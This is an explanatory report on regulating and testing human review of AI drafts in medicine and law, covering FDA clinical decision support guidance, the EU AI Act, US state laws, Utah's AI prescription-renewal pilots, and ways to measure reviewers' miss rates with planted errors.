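American medical regulation puts part of the burden on the people who make the software. US law treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions:

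1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition requires that the doctor be able to check the software's advice, but it does not require the doctor to do so. Software that fails the condition is still legal, but it remains a medical device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The guidance is also not binding, so a company can try to satisfy the law in another way.

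To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe the software's purpose and the information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how it works, what data they developed it on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. Makers should put the most useful information first to limit how much the doctor has to read.

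A summary of clinical studies can help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but a doctor needs the facts about the patient to tell whether a particular recommendation is wrong. If the software recommends a dose and shows that it had no recent kidney result, she knows to look for one. An explanation alone may not enable anyone to review a recommendation, since lay people in the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues followed wrong diagnoses that came with plausible reasons.

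### When a decision is too urgent to review

The FDA issued its current guidance on January 6, 2026, and revised it on January 29. The FDA considers that software for a "critical, time-sensitive" decision does not meet the fourth condition, because a professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation.

The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance considered urgency under the third condition. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that the agency thought highly automated software for urgent decisions was more likely to replace a professional's judgement than to support it. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency has removed this interpretation from the third condition but still considers urgency under the fourth.

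The move matters because the FDA also announced in 2026 that it would not enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent software fails the fourth condition, so it cannot benefit. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says software that gives a single recommendation may fall outside the device category, but in its text the FDA still classifies it as a device and only promises not to enforce the rules.

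The guidance explains urgency through examples and does not define "time-critical":

| May escape FDA enforcement | Remains under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

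Cooley summarises the line as whether a response is needed immediately, "e.g., within 24 hours", but the FDA mentions 24 hours only in the heart example. Other examples are harder to classify. The software that Faruq and Deoras classify as time-critical includes a program that uses daily measurements to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need hospital care. Yet standard sets of orders for admitting patients to critical care can go unregulated if they meet the fourth condition. An article in the National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings.

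The FDA justifies the rule by saying that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Cooley, a law firm that advises software companies, objects that the agency's only citation for this is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. In newer experiments, time pressure increased reliance among pathologists but not among novices screening luggage, so these results only partly support the FDA's general claim.

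The rule has a simpler justification that does not depend on automation bias. If a proper review takes ten minutes and the doctor must act within two, she cannot complete it, however sceptical she is. So software for such a decision should not be exempt from regulation on the ground that she will review its output.

The same reasoning should apply to a doctor with a full inbox, but the FDA's test is based on the task the maker intends the software for. Software that matches patients with guidelines for high blood pressure can pass because the decision can usually wait. If a clinic then gives its doctors 30 seconds per recommendation, they have no more chance to review it than they would in an emergency, but the software's legal status stays the same. The test covers urgent cases but not workload, which is probably the more common reason doctors skip checks.

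Patients do not count as professionals, so the exclusion does not cover software that gives them or their carers medical recommendations. This follows from the fourth condition, since a patient usually can't judge the basis of a diagnosis. The FDA considers such software a device, though some of its other policies spare low-risk products from enforcement. A chatbot that people ask about their health may or may not be a device, because the legal definition depends on what the maker intends the product for.

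### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

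"Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. Awareness may also be a weak protection. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include AI that helps judges research and interpret the law and AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It postponed them until August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, a group that included many medical devices when the Act was adopted. The high-risk list covers research tools for courts but not for private lawyers, so judges may gain a legal right to software they can oversee before private lawyers do.

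### State laws that depend on human review

Several US states have made human review a condition for using AI in health care. California's AB 3030, enacted in 2024, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human professional, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

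Under the exemption, review replaces the warning, although a reviewer can miss errors. If the faulty replies in Biro and colleagues' experiment had been real messages in California, patients could have received the errors without notice that AI was involved. The notice on the elbow message in the first section gives a patient more information than the law requires once a message has been reviewed.

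The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft, which should catch some errors. Whether patients are safer overall depends on how many errors the reader catches and how much more careful patients would be if they saw the notice. A law that required the notice whether or not someone had read the draft would avoid this trade-off, though patients might then ignore a notice that appeared on every message.

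Texas's SB 1188, enacted in 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review all records created with it according to the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. California, by contrast, lets a practice choose between review and a notice. The Texas law allows civil penalties from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for the most serious kind.

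A 2025 Illinois law restricts the use of AI in therapy. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but AI may not conduct therapy with clients or make therapeutic decisions independently. It may produce a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation. Because AI may not conduct therapy, therapists don't have to check each sentence while a client waits for an answer, which none could do reliably. For treatment plans, the law relies on the therapist's approval, which she can easily record without comparing the plan with her own notes.

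### How the two professions compare

These AI laws don't cover most medical errors. A harmed patient can sue for negligence, and the court decides whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have in the same circumstances. Courts can take an emergency into account when they apply this standard, as they can under Rule 11.

| | Lawyers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Whoever signs the filing and, increasingly, the opposing lawyer | The clinician who treats the patient or uses the AI |
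| What they must check | Citations, quotations, legal claims and facts | Advice about the patient and, in Texas, all records created with AI |
| How thoroughly | A reasonable inquiry; in England, a comparison with authoritative sources | As a careful colleague would; some state laws require "review" |
| Whether time counts | For the depth of research, but rarely for an unchecked citation | In an emergency, but seldom for a heavy workload |
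| Who finds failures | Opponents and judges, often within weeks | Patients or later clinicians, and sometimes nobody |
| Penalty | Fines, costs or suspension, even if nobody suffers harm | Damages if a patient suffers harm, professional discipline, and fines under some state laws |

The legal rules are easier to enforce than the medical ones because briefs are public and anyone with a legal database can check their citations. A doctor's reply goes to one patient, who may recover despite an error or never connect a later illness with it. A court can also fine a lawyer for citing an invented case even if the citation didn't affect the outcome, while a patient claiming negligence must prove harm. A doctor who skips a check is therefore less likely to be penalized than a lawyer who does, even though a medical error can kill the patient.

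### Blame without time

The main objection to these rules is that they assign blame without making the check feasible. Suppose a doctor has 20 minutes to review 20 drafts, and a proper check takes three minutes per draft. She needs an hour, but under a duty to review every draft, she is responsible for whatever she misses in the 20 minutes she has. Her employer, who set that time limit, can point to the policy requiring her to check.

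Supporters of liability reply that an employer who has to pay for errors will allow more time to prevent them. This can work only if the employer bears enough of the cost of those errors. Suppose the doctor's time costs $3 a minute. The extra 40 minutes then cost $120 a day, or $30,000 over 250 working days. If the time prevents one serious injury every five years, and each injury causes a loss of $400,000, it prevents an average of $80,000 in losses a year, well above the $30,000 it costs. But if only one injured patient in five receives compensation, the employer saves $16,000 a year and has no financial reason to pay for the time.

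The reply is stronger for law firms, because opponents find many of the errors and the embarrassment is public. Its strength also depends on who is penalized. A fine on a junior lawyer doesn't penalize the partner who set her workload. *Ayinde*'s warning to managing partners avoids this problem, as does the order in *Lexos* that made the lead lawyer certify his firm's procedures. Neither may help a public defender or legal-aid lawyer, since the threat of a fine doesn't enable her office to hire more staff.

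Liability can also lead hospitals to add paperwork instead of checking. A hospital that fears a lawsuit could add a box for doctors to tick before they send a draft. Ticking the box takes a second per message and gives the hospital evidence against the doctor, while 40 more minutes a day for checking would cost the hospital $30,000 a year. Unless someone tests whether the review catches errors, a court may find it hard to tell a hospital that added the box from one that added the time.

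Regulators can limit a checker's workload directly. Under US laboratory rules, people who screen Pap smears and similar samples by eye may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves an average of nearly five minutes per slide. None of the AI rules described here sets a similar limit, but a hospital could set its own for AI drafts, based on how long a real check takes.

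## How to test whether human review works

To find out whether a doctor catches errors in AI drafts, a hospital has to mix in drafts it knows are wrong while she works at her usual pace, and count how many she corrects. Limiting her to 20 drafts a day or requiring her to review them doesn't show whether she catches errors, and her signature shows at most that she looked. The test result would be assurance, meaning evidence, open to inspection, that a system and the people who check it meet a stated safety standard.

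### Four numbers to measure

The hospital should measure the AI's error rate, the reviewer's miss rate, how often she replaces correct advice with wrong advice, and how many minutes she spends on each draft, all under normal working conditions. A doctor with a free afternoon to review ten drafts may catch nearly every error, but that wouldn't reliably show how many she catches between appointments.

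Suppose that 2% of drafts are wrong and that reviewers miss two thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's inbox experiment did. Of every 1,000 drafts, 20 are wrong, and one reviewer misses about 13 of them. A second, equally good reviewer who works independently also misses two thirds of those, leaving about 9. But if she misses 90% of those 13 because the same errors look plausible to both reviewers, about 12 remain. The table assumes that each review takes three minutes.

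| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Total reviewing time | Extra hours per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 hours | – |
| One reviewer | 13.3 | 50 hours | 7.5 |
| Two independent reviewers | 8.9 | 100 hours | 11 |
| Two reviewers who tend to miss the same errors | 12 | 100 hours | 38 |

In the last case, the hospital would probably do better to give the first reviewer twice as long.

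The table's figures also hold only if reviewers never add mistakes to correct drafts. If the first reviewer added a mistake to seven of the 980 correct drafts, she would cancel out her corrections, so the test has to include correct drafts too.

### How many planted errors are enough

If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance that she catches all of n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that her miss rate is below 5%, a hospital needs a perfect score that someone with a 5% miss rate would achieve no more than 5% of the time:

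0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

She therefore has to catch all 59 seeded errors. If she misses one, the hospital needs at least 93 seeded errors in total, with no other misses, to reach the same conclusion.

A small test can reveal poor review, but a good result doesn't prove that review works. One of the 20 physicians in Biro's study corrected all four errors, but someone who misses half of all errors would do that one time in 16.

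Pooling the results of several doctors makes the test quicker, but it can hide a weak reviewer. If nine doctors catch everything and a tenth misses 30%, the team's average miss rate is only 3%. A hospital that wants to make a claim about missed diagnoses also has to plant that kind of error, because a doctor who corrects 59 misspelt drug names has not shown that she would notice a reply that mistakes a diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

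### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used this method for years. Security screeners look at X-ray images of bags, and *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes them making each decision within seconds.

Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that an airport security officer could work for years without seeing one. Many airports therefore use software that inserts pre-recorded images of weapons into the X-ray images of some bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this software, and airports also use the results to identify officers who miss too many of the inserted weapons.

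The scores appear to reflect real detection skill. At one European airport, an officer's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 false threats, and it predicted how well the officer caught testers carrying real prohibited items.

The same data can show when people begin to tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which officers with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. The European Union lets officers screen bags for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. A hospital could use seeded errors to find out whether a doctor checks the twentieth draft less well than the first.

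Fake threat images are a good test of security screeners only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of these images, and 24% had visible flaws while 26% showed an unrealistic scenario. An officer who recognises a fake by its blurred edge scores well without being better at finding bombs. Convincing errors are probably harder to create for medical drafts, because a wrong dose has to look plausible for the patient's age, diagnosis and other drugs.

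### Second readers and double checks

In Britain's breast-screening programme, two people read each mammogram, and a third reader or a group usually settles disagreements. A 2008 review by Taylor and Potts found that double reading with such arbitration detected slightly more cancers than single reading and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Arbitration matters because recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would find more cancers but also raise more false alarms.

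With two independent reviewers, a tester can also estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch of drafts and the other finds 10, six of them the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so she probably finds about half of all errors. Since she found 10, the total is about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. If both tend to overlook the same errors, the true number remaining is higher.

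Double checks of medicines show how easily a second check can stop being independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, but the second nurse checked only 36 independently. In nearly all the other cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as a calculated dose. Required double checks made no significant difference to the number of errors, though the study could not rule out a modest benefit.

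A doctor who reads an AI draft before the patient's message is in much the same position as the second nurse.

### Usability tests and safety cases

Medical device makers have to consider user error before selling a device. In a usability test, nurses, doctors or patients carry out the riskiest tasks with the device under realistic conditions while researchers record their mistakes. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. A fault that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 users. A realistic test of how people review AI drafts would include a full inbox, interruptions and a few wrong drafts.

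In England, two NHS standards require broader evidence. DCB0129 applies to the makers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

For AI-drafted replies, one hazard would be that a doctor sends a draft that overlooks an emergency. The hospital might list "a clinician reviews every draft" as the safeguard. If its only evidence is the policy, it hasn't shown that clinicians catch these errors. It could test this by seeding drafts with errors and measuring the share that clinicians miss. Neither standard specifies an acceptable miss rate, so the hospital has to choose a limit and defend it.

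### Physicians who review an AI's consultations

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers tested a design that lets the reviewer compare an AI's draft with the full transcript of the patient interview. The AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios without giving them medical advice, then wrote a note and a proposed message with a diagnosis and plan. An experienced physician could edit both and either approve the message or ask for a further consultation. For comparison, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians did not know whether the AI or a clinician had conducted each interview.

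Reviewing the AI's work took about 60% as long as a complete text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study, though comparing times across studies is rough. If a consultation takes 15 minutes, a review takes nine, and twenty reviews take three hours. The saving is real, but doctors have far less than nine minutes for each message between appointments.

The physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%) and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). Independent raters still judged the quality of the overall result favourably in 68.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% when doctors conducted the interviews and 43.3% when nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. The quality of the diagnoses therefore seems to come mostly from the AI's interview and draft, not from the review.

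The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show how often physicians would have stopped a dangerous message. They note that their design does not match current clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

### Utah reduces review in stages

Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions with less and less human review. Its pilot with the company Doctronic began in January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression.

 

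The system may only renew existing prescriptions, for up to 90 days, and may not handle controlled substances or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physician review of prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move to the second phase.

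In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that a physician reviewed every refill decision and the programme was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". Requiring review does not show that physicians catch the system's mistakes, and the department's conclusion needs evidence that they do.

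TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

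Other early signs are mildly encouraging. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its system and its physicians as more than moderate risk. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities.

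The percentages all measure agreement, which can be high because the AI is right or because the physicians are not looking closely. The physicians also judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, two physicians could both wrongly approve the renewal. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, but that finding is open to the same doubt.

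If physicians reviewed 250 prescriptions and found no mistakes, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%, assuming the physicians noticed every mistake. If they noticed only a third of mistakes, the limit would be about 3.6%. The state therefore needs to know the physicians' miss rate before it can use their approvals to put a limit on the error rate.

A newer Utah pilot sets numerical conditions for relaxing physician review. Nolla Health's system prescribes acne treatments, and two physicians review every prescription at first. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the company can move to later review, and eventually to a 10% sample, only if physicians agree with at least 95% of prescriptions and the system misses no "hard stops". Hard stops are cases the system must refuse or refer, such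 as a pregnant patient. Two physicians who approved everything without reading it would help the company meet the first condition, with 100% agreement. The hard-stop condition is a better test because someone can establish whether a patient is pregnant without relying on the reviewer's opinion of the prescription.

FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that in October 2026 Utah announced a network of outside evaluators to assess the AI products. The evaluators could also test human review by adding a few unsafe prescription renewals to the physicians' review queue and having the software block any that are approved before they reach a pharmacy.

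Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the state.

### Matching the check to the stakes and the time

Utah bases the amount of review mainly on how many cases the system has handled. An institution could also base it on how much harm an error would do and how much time the reviewer has. The following scheme has four levels.

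| Level | When it fits | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full source check | An error could do serious harm and there is time to check everything | A chemotherapy plan; a brief for an appeal | A low miss rate for each serious kind of error |
| Targeted check | An error could do serious harm, time is limited, and the institution knows where the AI tends to fail | A reply about new symptoms, checked for warning signs, drugs and test results | Proof that the dangerous errors are in the parts that people check |
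| Sampling | Errors are minor and easy to reverse | Reminders about appointments; a first sorting of documents | A low error rate in the AI's own output |
| No use of the AI | An error could do serious harm and nobody can check in time | An unfamiliar drug dose during a resuscitation | None, because the AI plays no part |

People can sometimes make time for a higher level of review. A lawyer can cut the citations she has no time to check. A doctor can't drop patients, but she may be able to leave routine messages until tomorrow. Citation-checking software can also do some of the lawyer's work, as long as she allows for its errors.

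Sampling measures the error rate but stops very few errors. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-written reminders a month and five are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the five. Over a year, the samples would give the clinic a fair idea of the error rate, but about nine in ten of the faulty reminders would still go out unchecked. Sampling alone is therefore acceptable for minor errors, such as a wrong room number, but not for dangerous ones, such as a wrong dose.

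The last level has an exception for urgent alerts, such as stroke alerts, if trials have shown that patients do better when doctors respond at once. The hospital should then rely on the trials and not claim that human review makes the alert safe.

### What planted errors cost

Reviewing drafts with planted errors takes time that doctors could spend on real patients. At three minutes each, reviewing 59 of these drafts takes each doctor only about three hours. Collecting the results takes much longer. If one draft in 50 contains a planted error and a doctor reviews 20 drafts a day, she will need about 148 working days to see 59.

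Planting errors more often would speed up the test but distort it, since people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Even one planted error in every 50 drafts would double the number of wrong drafts in the earlier illustration. The planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert to real ones, so a hospital that stopped planting them should not assume that the measured miss rate would still hold.

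The more serious objection is that a planted error could reach a patient. Airport software can reveal that a threat was fake as soon as the officer has decided, and the bag never contained a weapon. A wrong draft attached to a real patient's message is more dangerous because a doctor might act on it by telephone before the software can intervene. Using invented patients removes most of this risk if the software cannot send their messages anywhere, but they are easier to recognise as fakes. A law firm should use copies of old briefs, because an invented case accidentally left in a current brief could lead to a fine.

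Staff should know that planted errors exist, but not where they are. They should also know how the results will be used. If a hospital disciplines people who miss errors but ignores their workload, doctors will have good reason to oppose the test, and the hospital will learn little about whether three minutes per draft is enough.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Review can also do more harm than good, as edits to the AI's diagnoses did in the Google study. An institution that finds the same pattern in its own tests has strong reason to review less or differently.

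A clinic could have the AI check the clinician, as Penda Health does in Nairobi, or let reviewers overturn a recommendation only when they can point to a fact that contradicts it, such as a test result. The second option should prevent some harmful changes based on hunches, but it would also stop reviewers from acting on some correct ones. Giving reviewers a mix of sound advice and deliberately planted errors would show which effect is larger.

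Better models make it safer on average to defer to AI, but evidence is still needed because a system that performs very well on average can fail badly on one kind of patient, and its maker can change it after testing. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy scholar whose commentary TechTarget describes, warns that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool without facing the original level of scrutiny. A hospital that has reduced human review because one version tested well should therefore restore full review for the next version until it passes the same tests.

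The law will also require some professionals to keep reviewing AI advice, whether or not they improve the result. Their institutions can still use the four measurements to decide what those professionals should check. For example, a physician may add little to a model's list of diagnoses but notice that its questions to a nauseated patient did not cover possible pregnancy.
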